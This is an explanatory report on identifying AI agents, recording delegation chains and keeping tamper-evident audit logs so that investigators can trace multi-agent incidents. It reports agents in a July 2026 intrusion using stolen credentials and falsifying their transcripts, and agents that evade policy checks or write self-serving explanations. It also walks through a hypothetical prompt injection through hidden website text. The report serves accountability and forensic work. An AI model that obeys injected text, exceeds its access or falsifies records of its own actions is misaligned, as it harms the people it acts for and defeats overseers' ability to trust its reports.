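*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, an identifier with attached information that others could look up. After an incident, an investigator could use the ID to find out whom to investigate, and someone facing a malfunctioning agent could find out whom to ask to shut it down. According to the paper, IDs are most warranted where a system could have a large effect on the world, for example by making payments or contacting people.

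Such an ID is only as reliable as the party behind it. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, a common way for agents to find one another, already has each agent publish an "Agent Card" with its name, address, skills and login requirements. The publisher can sign the card to protect it from tampering. But as Otsuka and colleagues note, no third party verifies the card's contents, so a dishonest operator can publish false information.

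One solution is to link the agent to an organisation that someone has already checked. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees a worldwide system of 20-character codes that identify companies in financial transactions. *Agents are going rogue, and it’s up to the identity sector* (McConvey, 2026) lists GLEIF among the bodies working on ways to verify agents. If the purchasing agent's certificate contained the printing firm's code, the supplier could look up the firm's registered name and address. Because the codes are public, anyone could copy one into a certificate, so the supplier would also need a signature showing that the printing firm had authorised this agent to use its code.

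SpruceID, which sells digital identity software and so has a commercial interest in the question, argued in comments to NIST that every working agent should have an identifier tied to the organisation that owns it, with a delegation chain back to a responsible legal person. It proposed keeping the identity stable for auditing and issuing permissions only for particular tasks. This division is sensible because an investigator six months later needs the identifier to refer to the same agent, but the agent's permission to make a purchase doesn't need to last that long.

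Large organisations have yet to achieve this. In August 2026 Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said that the federal government had no unified system across its agencies for establishing AI agents' identities, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

### NIST's advice

NIST began its work on the subject in February 2026, when Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task, whether to tie it to particular hardware or to an organisation, and how to bind it to a human. The August post drew on the public's replies. NIST also announced in August that a second post would state the principles that a durable design needs. That post, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026),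 followed on 27 October.

By August NIST had taken a position on several of the questions it had asked. It wants each agent to have a unique identifier and its own credentials and permissions, all bound to the identity of the user or system that operates it. Short-lived agents should have short-lived credentials that work only at the intended service. Permissions should narrow as agents delegate. NIST thinks organisations can do much of this now with OAuth and SPIFFE, and regards the failure to do so as an old mistake that agents have made more dangerous.

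NIST is less confident about agents used by consumers. A company can require its own purchasing agent to use a proper credential, but a shop has no such control over a customer's assistant, and may be unable to tell the two apart if they share a login. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops replacements for passwords, is exploring credentials that would tie agents to their users, but NIST says this work is at an early stage. It expects people to keep sharing passwords until the secure method is also easy.

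NIST also warns against relying on human approval. A firm might have its authorisation server prompt Ana on her phone whenever the agent tries to spend money, and keep her answer as proof that she agreed. If the prompts come every few minutes, she will start tapping "allow" without reading them. The log would then show consent she hardly gave, which could mislead a court more than no record would.

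### A valid credential and the wrong outcome

Even perfect credentials do not always identify who caused an agent's action. Suppose the supplier's website in the paper order contains hidden text that instructs AI agents to order in thousands, and the sub-agent obeys. Its token is genuine and validly signed, and its scope includes ordering. The records correctly show that the sub-agent placed the order under Ana's authority, but the token does not identify the person who caused the order by writing the hidden text.

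The fault can also lie with one of the firm's own agents. Suppose a stock-checking agent wrote 4,000 in a shared spreadsheet when it should have written 40, and the sub-agent copied the figure. The stock-checking agent delegated nothing, so it appears in no `act` field. A delegation chain records how authority passed between agents, but mistakes can spread through anything agents read. Finding the cause therefore requires both the chain and records of what each agent read and did.

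Otsuka and colleagues identify five gaps in current identity systems. Semantic intent verification covers the hidden-text case, since existing methods establish who is calling but not what the caller is about to do or whether its principal wanted it. Recursive delegation accountability covers the problem with nested actors. Agent identity integrity concerns whether the agent behind a credential has changed since receiving the credential. The other two, "governance opacity and enforcement" and "operational sustainability", concern the oversight and upkeep of identity systems. Upkeep is a burden because there are so many identities to manage. One analysis they cite found 144 non-human identities for every human one in large organisations.

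Some researchers have tried to close the integrity gap by putting a hash of the model's parameters and the software version in the agent's identity document, so that any change to the model invalidates the identity. This suits a firm that runs its own model. The printing firm probably rents one and can't hash parameters it never sees, so the vendor would have to certify them. Even then, the hash would match while the agent followed the hidden instructions, because those arrive as text and leave the model unchanged.

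The chain can also break at the last step, when an agent uses a tool. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Otsuka and colleagues observe that an MCP tool call contains no verifiable reference to the consent or policy that justified it. The printing firm may therefore be unable to show which of Ana's requests led to a call, even if the supplier knows which sub-agent made it.

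They argue that more engineering alone won't close any of the five gaps. That seems right for intent, because a person's wishes are often vague and a signature can't make them precise. It seems too pessimistic for delegation, where the drafts already describe workable methods and the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt the same one.

### Operators who will not register

Criminals have no reason to give their agents honest credentials. They could run agents with no identity, register them to a shell company, or steal someone else's login. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 used ordinary users' stolen credentials. A rule requiring agents to identify themselves would have done little to stop them, because they would have looked like those users. Their operator, OpenAI, was not malicious, but the agents still had no reason to show Hugging Face credentials of their own.

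The usual reply is that services can refuse to deal with unidentified agents. The supplier might let anyone browse its catalogue but accept large orders only from agents with a credential traceable to a registered company. This would make fraud at the supplier harder and give honest operators a reason to register, since their agents would get better access. This approach works only where the service can recognise an agent, which NIST concedes is difficult when the agent logs in as a person. To trace operators who want to stay hidden, investigators need methods that don't depend on the agent's cooperation.

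Identifiers are much more useful for accidents. The printing firm doesn't want 4,000 reams of paper and the supplier doesn't want them returned, so both benefit from finding the faulty agent quickly.

### Following a person across services

Honest users also have a reason to object. Flanagan worries that if services can link an agent's activities to one another and to its user, they will learn far more about the user than they do from web browsing. In her example, a traveller asks an agent to find a flight that accommodates a medical condition, stays under a certain price, and gets the traveller to a job interview without the current employer finding out. If the traveller used the airline's website directly, the airline would see only a search for flights, but the agent's instructions could reveal the medical condition, the budget and the plan to leave the job.

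Registering operators instead of users protects the privacy of only some users. If Ana's firm runs the purchasing agent, the supplier can identify the firm without identifying Ana. But when someone runs an agent on a personal account, an identifier for the operator also identifies the user. A permanent identifier would reduce privacy further, because the services that received it could link their records about that person.

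Flanagan's answer starts from the fact that a service can check an agent's authority without learning who granted it. The supplier needs to know that someone at the printing firm with a large enough budget approved the order, but it doesn't need Ana's name. RFC 8693 already lets a token represent the user pseudonymously or anonymously. The authorisation server could put "buyer-7f3" in the `sub` field for this supplier, use a different pseudonym for the next one, and keep a list linking both to Ana. If something went wrong, the supplier would report the pseudonym, and the printing firm could look it up.

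A supplier that saw every nested actor in the chain of agents could also learn a good deal about how the printing firm organises its work. Prasad and colleagues therefore include options for disclosing the full chain, part of it, or only the actor.

Zero-knowledge proofs go further by using cryptography to prove that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. An agent could prove that it holds a valid credential from a registered company with permission to spend £500, without identifying the company or the user. Otsuka and colleagues note that such proofs can also stop services from linking an agent's separate visits.

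That last property makes a collective harder to trace. If no service can tell that two visits came from the same agent, a victim can't either, and three hundred bad orders might look like they came from three hundred strangers. The pseudonym list is a reasonable compromise because it hides Ana from the supplier but lets the printing firm identify her after a complaint. However, the firm has to keep the list and hand over the right name even when the complaint is about the firm itself.

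## Recording actions across many agents and organisations

Credentials can establish which agent made a request and whose authority it used, but they don't record what the agent did next or why. To find that out, an investigator needs records from every agent involved and a way to tell which records belong together. Suppose Ruth asks her AI assistant to book a cheap flight to Oslo. The assistant contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and Ruth ends up with a business-class ticket she can't cancel. Without linked records, she can't tell which of the three agents made the mistake, so she doesn't know whom to ask for a refund. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) uses a case like this to explain the problem.

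### Log lines and audit records

The airline's server probably keeps a log already. Its entry for Ruth's ticket might look like this:

```
10:04:11  POST /tickets  client=agency-7  201 Created
```

An engineer can see from this line that the agency's software asked for a ticket and got one. The line doesn't mention Ruth, her assistant or the most she was willing to pay, and the airline can't work back from it to her request. An audit record of the same event would add:

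- the actor, which is the instance of the airline's agent that issued the ticket
- the principal, Ruth
- the authority, such as permission to book one flight for at most €300
- the triggering event, which is the numbered request from the agency's agent.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes recording that an action happened from recording enough to reconstruct it. For example, a log may list every database query but omit the search terms needed to reconstruct them. The paper also proves that if a rule depends on a field missing from all the relevant records, nobody can determine from those records whether an agent broke the rule, however many events they contain. If no company stored Ruth's €300 limit, nobody could tell from the logs whether the ticket exceeded it.

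The record should also include failed attempts and approvals. In an example from Nian and colleagues, the log shows that an agent read customer records and then sent an email. It doesn't show that the agent first tried to send a different email, that a policy check blocked it, or that a person approved a reworded version. Without a record of those steps, an auditor can't tell an ordinary email from an attempt to get around a rule.

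Recording all this need not slow agents down much. Nian and colleagues describe Aegis, a program that sits between an agent and its tools, checks each call, and stores the arguments, the output and the time. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, which is negligible compared with the one to thirty seconds a language model typically takes to respond. Members of the same research group built Aegis, so an independent measurement would be useful. Aegis records the agent that made a call more reliably than the agents further up the chain. At the airline, it would record the airline's agent but probably not Ruth.

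### Each party writes its own records

Kühlewind and Birkholz propose a way to recover that missing part. In their draft of September 2026, no central observer watches the whole transaction. Each party records its own part in one of four formats:

| Record type | What it contains | Example from Ruth's booking |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Prompts, answers, approvals and refusals, including conversations between agents | Ruth asks for a cheap flight |
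| Delegation | Who passed authority to whom, with its scope and limits | The assistant authorises the agency's agent to book |
| Action | A call to a tool or service, recorded where it takes effect | The airline issues the ticket |
| Authorisation transition | A change in permissions, such as a new approval or a revocation | Ruth raises her price limit |

Authorisation transitions need their own records because an agent's permissions can change during a task. If Ruth raises her limit at 10:02 and the airline issues the ticket at 10:04, an auditor needs to know what the limit was at 10:04. The auditor can work out which permissions were in force at any moment by reading the transition records in order.

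A simplified delegation record for the second handoff might look like this:

```
{ "event_id": "del-2",
  "trace_id": "trip-81",
  "parent_id": "del-1",
  "type": "delegation",
  "delegator": "ruth-assistant",
  "delegatee": "agency-agent",
  "scope": ["book_flight"],
  "constraints": { "max_price": "EUR 300",
                   "expires_at": "18:00" } }
```

Every record for Ruth's request has the same `trace_id`. The `parent_id` is the number of the event that led to the recorded one, in this case Ruth's grant of authority to her assistant. These identifiers, the current actor, the person it acts for and the list of earlier actors make up the audit context, which travels with each request from one company to the next. An agent can send it in the headers of a web request or inside its access token.

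After a complaint, the auditor joins the records:

1. The auditor asks each company for every record marked `trip-81`.
2. Starting from the ticket, the auditor follows each `parent_id` back to Ruth's request.
3. The auditor compares the limits at each handoff.

If the assistant never passed on the €300 limit, Ruth should complain to the company that runs her assistant. If the assistant passed it on but the agency's agent left it out of its request to the airline, the agency is at fault. If the limit reached the airline, the airline's agent ignored it. This comparison requires a shared vocabulary for permissions, which services still lack. The field names in the draft are placeholders, and the only limit in the sample delegation record is an expiry time.

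The auditor doesn't have to trust the agents, because the airline records the request it received and a false account from the agency would conflict with that record. Kühlewind and Birkholz also want the records stored separately from the agent, because an agent that records itself can offer an outsider little proof. They allow a cheaper arrangement in which each agent runs its own store and sends copies to the agent it is dealing with. This requires more trust in each operator, but two companies with opposing interests would at least hold the same record. Attestation and transparency logs can strengthen the evidence.

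Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that the design fails if a service refuses to record what happened or if all the operators collude. An airline that might have to pay a refund has some reason to refuse. Ruth would still have the other companies' records of what they asked for. Those records might be enough to win the argument, but they would not show what the airline's agent did.

Sharing the audit context also gives companies information about one another, much as nested tokens do. Kühlewind and Birkholz point out that people already use similar data from existing systems to profile accounts and plan attacks. They suggest replacing the list of earlier actors with a meaningless code before the context leaves a company, and recording a hash of a conversation instead of its text. The auditor then depends on the company to keep the originals and hand them over, as with pseudonyms for users.

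### What tracing tools leave out

Engineers who run large websites have dealt with part of this problem for years. Loading one page can involve dozens of internal services, and when the page is slow, someone has to find out which service caused the delay. The usual solution, distributed tracing, gives each request an identifier that every service passes on. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, defines a common header for this purpose in its Trace Context standard:

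```
traceparent: 00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01
```

The long number identifies the whole request, and the shorter one identifies the step that made this call. The first two digits give the version of the format, and the last two indicate whether the caller may have recorded the step. Each service stores its own step, called a span, with its start time, end time and the parent span's number. Software can then assemble the spans into a tree.

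The audit context works in much the same way, and Kühlewind and Birkholz regard Trace Context as a possible basis for it. But its header shows only that one step led to another, so they would have to add who took the step, who delegated it and what permissions applied at the time.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for tracing data, adapts tracing to AI agents in its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. Its agent spans have fields for the agent's name, identifier and version, the conversation, the model and the number of tokens used. These help show why an agent is slow or expensive. However, the fields for creating an agent don't include its principal or its authority. A company can add its own fields for these, but another company's software won't be able to interpret them.

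Other choices in the conventions suit debugging better than accountability. Operators have to opt in to recording the messages sent to the model, so the log may not contain Ruth's actual words. The field for the model vendor holds the tracing software's best guess. Many vendors accept requests in OpenAI's format, so a span could list OpenAI when another company's model handled the request. Tracing systems also often keep only a sample of requests to save money. A sample is enough to find a slow server, but Ruth's booking happens only once, and the evidence of it is lost if the sample leaves it out.

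The conventions are also still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, reported in May that they remained in development and that every release from version 1.37 to 1.41 had changed them. Version 1.37 renamed the field for the model vendor. OpenTelemetry advises that software built for earlier versions keep producing the old format by default. This avoids breaking a company's existing tools, but the agency and the airline could both follow the advice and still use different names for the same field.

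### Provenance graphs

A trace shows which step called which, but may not show what information each step used. A provenance graph records this too. PROV, the W3C's standard for such graphs, has three kinds of node. An entity is a piece of data, an activity is something that happened, and an agent is a person, organisation or program that bears responsibility for an activity. Labelled arrows between nodes show that an activity *used* an entity, an entity *was generated by* an activity, or an activity *was associated with* an agent.

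In Ruth's case, the agency's fare search is an activity that generated a list of fares. The booking is another activity, which used that list and generated the ticket. Following the arrows back from the ticket leads to the fare list, the search and the agency's agent. If the fare list were faulty, following the arrows forward from it would lead to every other ticket the agency booked using that list.

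In *PROV-AGENT*, Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025) extend the standard with nodes for AI agents, prompts, model calls, responses and tool calls. This lets an investigator distinguish a tool's action from the model response that informed it. They tried the system on software for a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. After the printer finishes each layer of a part, a simulation predicts the results of several possible settings for the next layer, a program scores them, and an AI agent asks GPT-4o to choose. Each choice influences the next, so one bad decision can spoil many later layers. An engineer who finds a flaw in layer 50 can use the graph to work back through the earlier decisions to the prompts and sensor readings behind them.

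The evaluation was preliminary. The live link between the sensors and the simulation was unfinished, and the software recorded little about each agent beyond its identifier and name. Both sites also belonged to the same laboratory, so the test did not require competitors to share data. Building one graph for Ruth's booking would be much harder.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on records of agents' actions, points out that a log can show that a sub-agent sent a message but not that the message changed the outcome. Establishing that requires rerunning the task without the message or finding its influence in some other way. An agent's own explanation is weaker evidence still, because a model may cite a document it didn't use or act on a stored memory it never mentions.

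### Measuring how much of the chain survives

Nian and colleagues define two measures of how well records preserve a chain of responsibility. The chain for an action starts with the agent that carried it out and runs back to the principal. Attribution Completeness (AC) is the share of relevant actions whose whole chain an investigator can recover. Attribution Chain Depth (ACD) is the average number of parties the investigator can recover per action, counting back from the agent that acted and stopping at the first gap:

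```
AC  = actions with a fully recovered chain / all relevant actions
ACD = parties recovered, summed over all actions / all relevant actions
```

Suppose four actions matter in Ruth's booking. Her assistant checks her calendar, the agency's agent searches for fares, and the airline's agent issues the ticket and charges her card. The calendar check has a chain of two parties, the assistant and Ruth. The fare search has three, and the ticket and the payment have four each. If every record is available, AC is 4/4 = 1 and ACD is (2 + 3 + 4 + 4)/4 = 3.25.

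Now suppose the record of the agency's handoff to the airline is missing. The investigator can still trace the calendar check and the fare search to Ruth, but for the ticket and the payment can identify only the airline's agent. AC falls to 2/4 = 0.5, and ACD falls to (2 + 3 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1.75. The result depends on which record is lost:

| Missing delegation record | Calendar | Fares | Ticket | Payment | AC | ACD |
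|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 2 | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 1 | 3.25 |
| Agency to airline | 2 of 2 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.5 | 1.75 |
| Assistant to agency | 2 of 2 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| Ruth to assistant | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 | 2.25 |

Neither number is enough alone. Losing the record of either handoff between companies gives the same ACD, although one loss breaks two chains and the other breaks three. Losing the record of Ruth's grant of authority reduces AC to zero, because every chain ends with her, yet the investigator can still identify all three companies' agents. Operator attribution still succeeds almost completely, but this may be the worst loss for Ruth, because that record held the limit she set. ACD also depends on chain length, so a score of 2 would be perfect for an assistant that works alone for one person.

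The calculation assumes that nothing else reveals the missing handoff. In the design by Kühlewind and Birkholz, each action record also lists the earlier actors, so the investigator could still name everyone if one delegation record were lost. But the investigator would no longer have the scope and limits of that handoff, which are the subject of Ruth's dispute.

Both measures also require someone to know the true chains. Researchers can know them in a test by logging every action and then hiding some of the records. After a real incident, the investigator may not know that an action is missing. If a company reports an AC of 1 for its live systems, this means only that it found no gaps.

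### Where chains fail

Summarising the chain of delegation is a common way to lose it. Suppose the agency's agent gives the work to three sub-agents, one to search, one to compare fares and one to book. If the agency stores only "agent selected fare", nobody can find out later which sub-agent went wrong. In *SARC*, a proposed design for enforcing rules on agents as they run, Besanson (2026) argues that such a summary also hides whether an agent was carrying out a delegated decision or making its own. Even when every action has a name attached, its connection to the original principal can become unclear after several handoffs, which Besanson calls attribution dilution.

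The proposed remedy stores the trace as a tree, with each sub-agent's full records attached beneath the task that started it. Every entry would include the chain of principals and agents, the agent that chose the action, the agent that carried it out, the tool, the authority remaining after all the handoffs, and the rules the system checked. Recording who chose the action separately from who carried it out is especially useful, because errors in planning and execution need different repairs.

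Besanson tested the wider design on a simulated purchasing task, with 50 runs of 1,000 orders each, and a checking program found no structural faults in the traces. The test shows that a program can check records in this format, but not whether rival companies would fill them in fully, because the simulation produced its own records. Besanson also leaves one attack unsolved, in which someone who controls when an agent starts sub-agents deliberately lengthens the chain to make it harder to follow.

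Agents can also influence one another through channels outside the delegation chain that an operator may not think to log, such as OpenAI's package server or the printing firm's shared spreadsheet. Nian and colleagues cite research in which agents serving several users through one shared memory applied material from one user to another without any attacker. Suppose the agency's agent keeps notes on its customers and mistakenly applies another traveller's note, "business class only", to Ruth. AC could still be 1, because no delegation record is missing. A provenance graph could show the cause if the agency recorded when its agent wrote the note and when it read it.

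Records also get separated from the work they describe, because identifiers are usually lost when someone pastes an agent's output into an email or a customer-service system. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's choice of words, so that an auditor with the right keys can estimate which agent wrote which parts. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed about 82% to 87% of tokens correctly. In a harder test that removed all agent identifiers, its agent-level attribution accuracy was about 22% to 24%, compared with at most about 4% for the alternatives. That might help an investigator decide where to look, but it is far too low to support an accusation.

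A delegation chain can leave out agents that helped cause an outcome. Suppose a burst of searches by other companies' agents leads the airline's pricing agent to withdraw its cheap seats. The agency's agent then finds that the only fare under €300 is a business-class seat that Ruth can't cancel, and books it. Every agent in the delegation chain stayed within its authority. The pricing agent and the searching agents helped cause the result, but the chain doesn't include them because none of them acted on Ruth's behalf.

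For such cases, Nian and colleagues replace the chain with a graph, in which an arrow runs from one agent to another if the first agent's output influenced the second agent's action. The investigator then has to recover the part of the graph that led to the outcome. Nian and colleagues extend AC to this situation in principle but give no formula. A formula would seem to need a rule for where the graph stops, because the searching agents also had reasons for their searches, which could be traced back further.

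### What existing systems lack

Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works on tracing what agents do and found that most solve only one part of the problem. Some systems record tool calls, others check whether a source supports a claim, and others block unsafe actions, but few combine detailed provenance with several of these functions. They also record different things, and few formats cover messages between agents, tool results, memory and changes to outside systems together. For Ruth, this means all three companies could keep good records that still can't be combined.

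Testing is just as fragmented, with none of the 25 entries in the survey's benchmark catalogue covering the whole path from the information an agent receives, through its tools and memory, to its final action and any repair. This is difficult partly because competent people can draw different graphs of the same run. For example, they may disagree about whether a document that an agent read but didn't need counts as an influence. The survey also found little reporting of tamper-evident records.

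These findings cover the works that Wang and colleagues found by following citations from 15 starting points and judged without an independent second reviewer. A better system could exist outside that set, particularly inside a company that hasn't published it. Wang and colleagues' practical advice doesn't depend on the search being complete. They recommend that operators log individual steps and spend the rest of their budget on the ability to rerun a task with one input changed and on human review of whether the evidence supports each claim, because more detailed logs can't provide either.

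## Protecting the record against alteration and loss

Suppose the three companies behind Ruth's flight to Oslo all keep full, linked records and agree to share them. In the airline's log, the agency's request for the ticket contains no price limit. Ruth has good reason to doubt the log, because the airline would owe her a refund if the limit had arrived, and only the airline has controlled the log since the booking.

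The log could be wrong because the airline edited the request afterwards, deleted a second message that contained the limit, or recorded the request incorrectly from the start. A trustworthy log therefore needs integrity (nobody has changed a record), completeness (no record is missing) and truth (each record was correct when written). Cryptography secures integrity easily. Completeness is harder to secure, and no technical mechanism secures truth on its own.

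### Hash chains and Merkle trees

The simplest protection is a hash chain, in which each hash covers one record and the hash before it:

```
hash 1 = H(record 1)
hash 2 = H(hash 1, record 2)
hash 3 = H(hash 2, record 3)
```

If the airline changes record 2, hash 2 and every later hash change too. An outsider who keeps only the latest hash can therefore detect a change anywhere in the log, but the airline has to hand over that hash before it has a reason to alter the log.

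To prove that one old record belongs to the log, the airline must supply all the data needed to recompute the chain from that record to the end. Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* estimates that this could take 800 megabytes for a randomly chosen event in a log of 80 million, compared with 3 kilobytes for their prototype, which used a tree of hashes.

Such a tree is called a Merkle tree, after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle. The airline hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until a single hash remains, called the root. With eight records, the tree looks like this:

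```
                    root
            /                  \
        h(1-4)                h(5-8)
       /      \              /      \
   h(1-2)    h(3-4)      h(5-6)    h(7-8)
   /   \     /   \       /   \     /   \
  h1   h2   h3   h4     h5   h6   h7   h8
```

Suppose Ruth's ticket is record 6 and she already has the root. The airline gives her the record and the hashes h5, h(7-8) and h(1-4). She hashes the record to get h6 and combines it with h5 to get h(5-6). Combining that with h(7-8) gives h(5-8), and combining that with h(1-4) gives the root. If her result matches the root she already had, she knows that record 6 is in the log exactly as she received it, without having seen the other seven records.

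Each doubling of the log adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof, so a log of eight records (2 × 2 × 2) needs a proof of three hashes. Twenty doublings take a log from one record to 1,048,576, so proving that a record belongs to a log of a million takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

A log also grows, and Ruth needs to know that today's version still contains everything in yesterday's. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019), a guide to building such logs, shows how the airline can prove this. The airline gives Ruth the hashes of a few branches that both versions share and some from the newer part, and she uses them to compute both roots. In an example from *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts*, by Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, six hashes are enough to prove that a log of 104 entries still begins with the same 20.

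None of this requires much computing power. Crosby and Wallach's 2009 prototype logged 1,750 events a second on one processor core, and 10,500 when other hardware did the signing. Even at the slower rate, it would need less than twelve minutes to log all 1.2 million entries on the message board that OpenAI's agents used in July 2026.

### Transparency logs

The airline could still cheat by keeping two logs and showing Ruth a different root from the one it shows the agency. Each log would pass every check on its own. This is called equivocation, and a transparency log makes it hard to hide. The operator signs each root and anyone with access can compare them, so two conflicting roots are proof of cheating. An operator that lies to one reader also has to keep up the false version indefinitely, because that reader will expect every later root to be consistent with it.

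In June 2026 the IETF published a standard design for such logs, the result of its work on Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT). Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, wrote it mainly for statements about software, such as lists of a program's components, but the log can hold any kind of signed statement. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose using it for agents' audit records. For Ruth's ticket, it would work as follows:

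1. The airline signs its record of the sale, or a hash of the record if the contents are private.
2. A transparency service checks the signature and its own published rules about what it accepts.
3. The service adds the signed statement to its log.
4. The service returns a receipt, which is a signed proof that the statement is in the log. Anyone who has the service's public key can check the receipt without contacting the service.

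Once the airline has a receipt, it can't plausibly deny that the record existed in that form. But the protection starts only at registration, so if the airline registers its records once a day, it has up to a day to change them. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore want operators to register important records before the records leave the system that produced them, or as soon as the network allows.

The service should belong to someone with no interest in the dispute. Birkholz and colleagues don't require one central service, so an airline could register the same record with several. Somebody also has to check the logs. Crosby and Wallach stress that a log operator who knows nobody will audit an entry can change it without being caught. Ruth's phone could check a single receipt, but some checks require the whole log, and Google expects a small number of dedicated auditors to do those. Paying the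 auditors could easily cost more than running the log.

### Attestation

A receipt shows what the airline registered, but the airline may have altered its recording program to leave out price limits. Remote attestation addresses this by providing evidence about the software that produced a record. In 2023, the IETF set out a standard design for it called Remote Attestation Procedures (RATS).

Typically, a protected chip in the airline's server hashes the recording program's code and settings and signs the result. The server sends the signed hashes to a verifier, which compares them with the hashes of approved versions. If they match, the verifier signs a statement confirming the match, and the airline attaches it to the record. Ruth's auditor can then tell which program was running, and with what settings, when the server recorded the sale.

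Kühlewind and Birkholz describe attestation as a way to check whether a record is authentic, and transparency as a way to check whether it existed as claimed. A record can have both. They also use "attestation" for weaker evidence, including an agent's signature on its own account of what it did, so an auditor needs to check which kind of attestation a record has.

Attestation is probably harder to run than a transparency log. The airline needs suitable hardware, the maker of the recording program has to publish the measurements of each approved version, and an independent party has to run the verifier. Every software update changes the measurements. If an agent calls a rented model, the airline can attest its own server, but only the model vendor can attest the machines that run the model.

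A properly attested program can still record something false. If the airline strips the price limit from the agency's message before the program receives it, the program will record a request without a limit. An agent can also tamper with its own output before the program records it. Agents in the July 2026 intrusion falsified parts of their transcripts, and a hash taken afterwards would only have shown that the false text had not changed since.

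### Missing records and false ones

Birkholz and colleagues concede that registering a statement "only proves it was produced by an Issuer", and that an issuer can choose not to register some of its statements. The web has a partial remedy for missing records. Browsers use certificates to check that they have reached the real site. In *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling describe public logs for these certificates. They intend browsers eventually to refuse unlogged certificates, so that a company selling them would have no customers.

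The same pressure could work on agents wherever someone else has to accept the result. Ruth's card company could refuse to pay for any ticket that lacks a receipt for the matching record. That would force the airline to log the sale, but not the message containing her price limit, because the airline can complete the sale without logging that message.

Numbering helps auditors detect missing records that nobody else demands. If a program outside the airline's control numbers each incoming message, and the log goes from 41 to 43, an auditor can tell that a message is missing, but not what it was. This fails if the message reached the airline by a route that the program doesn't monitor.

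The best evidence that a record is true is usually a second record kept by someone with the opposite interest, such as the agency's own copy of its request. But two honestly kept records can match and still be false. If a faulty price feed showed both companies a price of €290 for a €900 ticket, both would record €290.

| Mechanism | Integrity | Completeness | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle tree with a published root | Yes, from publication onwards | Only for records already in the log | No |
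| Transparency log | Yes, and every reader can check for the same version | Only if others refuse unregistered records | No |
| Attestation | Shows which software wrote the record | Helps if that software records everything it receives | No, because the input may be false |
| Numbering by an independent program | Only when combined with hashes | Yes, on the routes it watches | No |
| Records from opposing parties | Exposes changes made by one side | Exposes omissions by one side | Good evidence, unless both sides collude or make the same mistake |

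### HANSARD and its independent witnesses

*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, August 2026) combines most of these mechanisms in one design. It starts from the problem that the suspects produce the record. An agent may expect an investigation and write innocent-sounding explanations, and whoever runs the logging system may be helping the agent. The design therefore treats an agent's account of its own reasoning as something to explain, never as evidence of what caused an action.

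The design places programs called witnesses at five points that an agent can hardly avoid: when it calls a model, uses a tool, sends a message to another agent, writes to memory or delegates a task. Each witness keeps its signing key in a protected part of the processor. The witness numbers the entries on each channel separately, links them in a hash chain, and continuously publishes the roots to a transparency log. If an entry disappears, the gap shows up as soon as the next entry arrives.

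A witness on tool calls would have recorded the July agents' requests to OpenAI's package server, even though nobody had expected the agents to communicate there. But if an agent used a channel with no witness, there would be no gap in the record to reveal it. Before the system starts, operators therefore have to publish a signed list of the channels they watch and the ones they know they don't. An investigator can then tell whether missing evidence was never collected or was lost later.

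Sardianos and colleagues also limit what an investigator may conclude from each kind of evidence:

| Tier | Evidence | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A plausible account pieced together from logs | A hypothesis |
| E1 | A sealed record from one witness, with proofs of integrity and completeness | A description of what the witness recorded, and advice on repairs |
| E2 | E1, plus reruns in which removing the suspected cause changes the outcome | A claim about causation |
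| E3 | E2, plus independent witnesses in separate organisations | A claim that names the responsible principal |

The highest tier a finding can reach depends on how the operator prepared. Without sealed records, every finding stays at E0, however careful the investigation. A finding can reach E3 only if organisations agree in advance to publish roots that others can check.

This rule should discourage investigators from accusing a company on the basis of one doubtful log, but it seems too strict to apply generally. In July 2026 there was no tamper-evident record of the agents' message board, so under it METR's findings would count only as hypotheses, even though a sampling test supported many of them. OpenAI's admission that the agents were its own would also count only as a hypothesis, although courts routinely rely on weaker evidence.

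The E2 tier can also be hard to reach. The investigator has to rerun the events without one agent, using the same model, settings and recorded tool results. If the vendor has changed the model without telling anyone, the rerun may be weak evidence, and Sardianos and colleagues would withhold the tier.

Removing one agent at a time can also miss the cause. Suppose the agency has three interchangeable booking agents, and each would have bought Ruth's business-class ticket if the others hadn't. Removing any one of them changes nothing, so none appears to have caused the purchase. Sardianos and colleagues call it "attribution laundering" when someone spreads an act across agents for this purpose. They propose a measure that exposes it:

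```
ρ = (effect of removing all agents
     − sum of the effects of removing each agent alone)
    / effect of removing all agents
```

Here, the effect is the fall in the probability of the bad outcome. For the three interchangeable agents, ρ is (1 − 0)/1 = 1, which means the group caused the purchase although no single member was decisive. If the three agents had worked in sequence, so that removing any one would have prevented the purchase, ρ would be (1 − 3)/1 = −2. The measure can't show intent, because many firms run spare agents to keep a service available.

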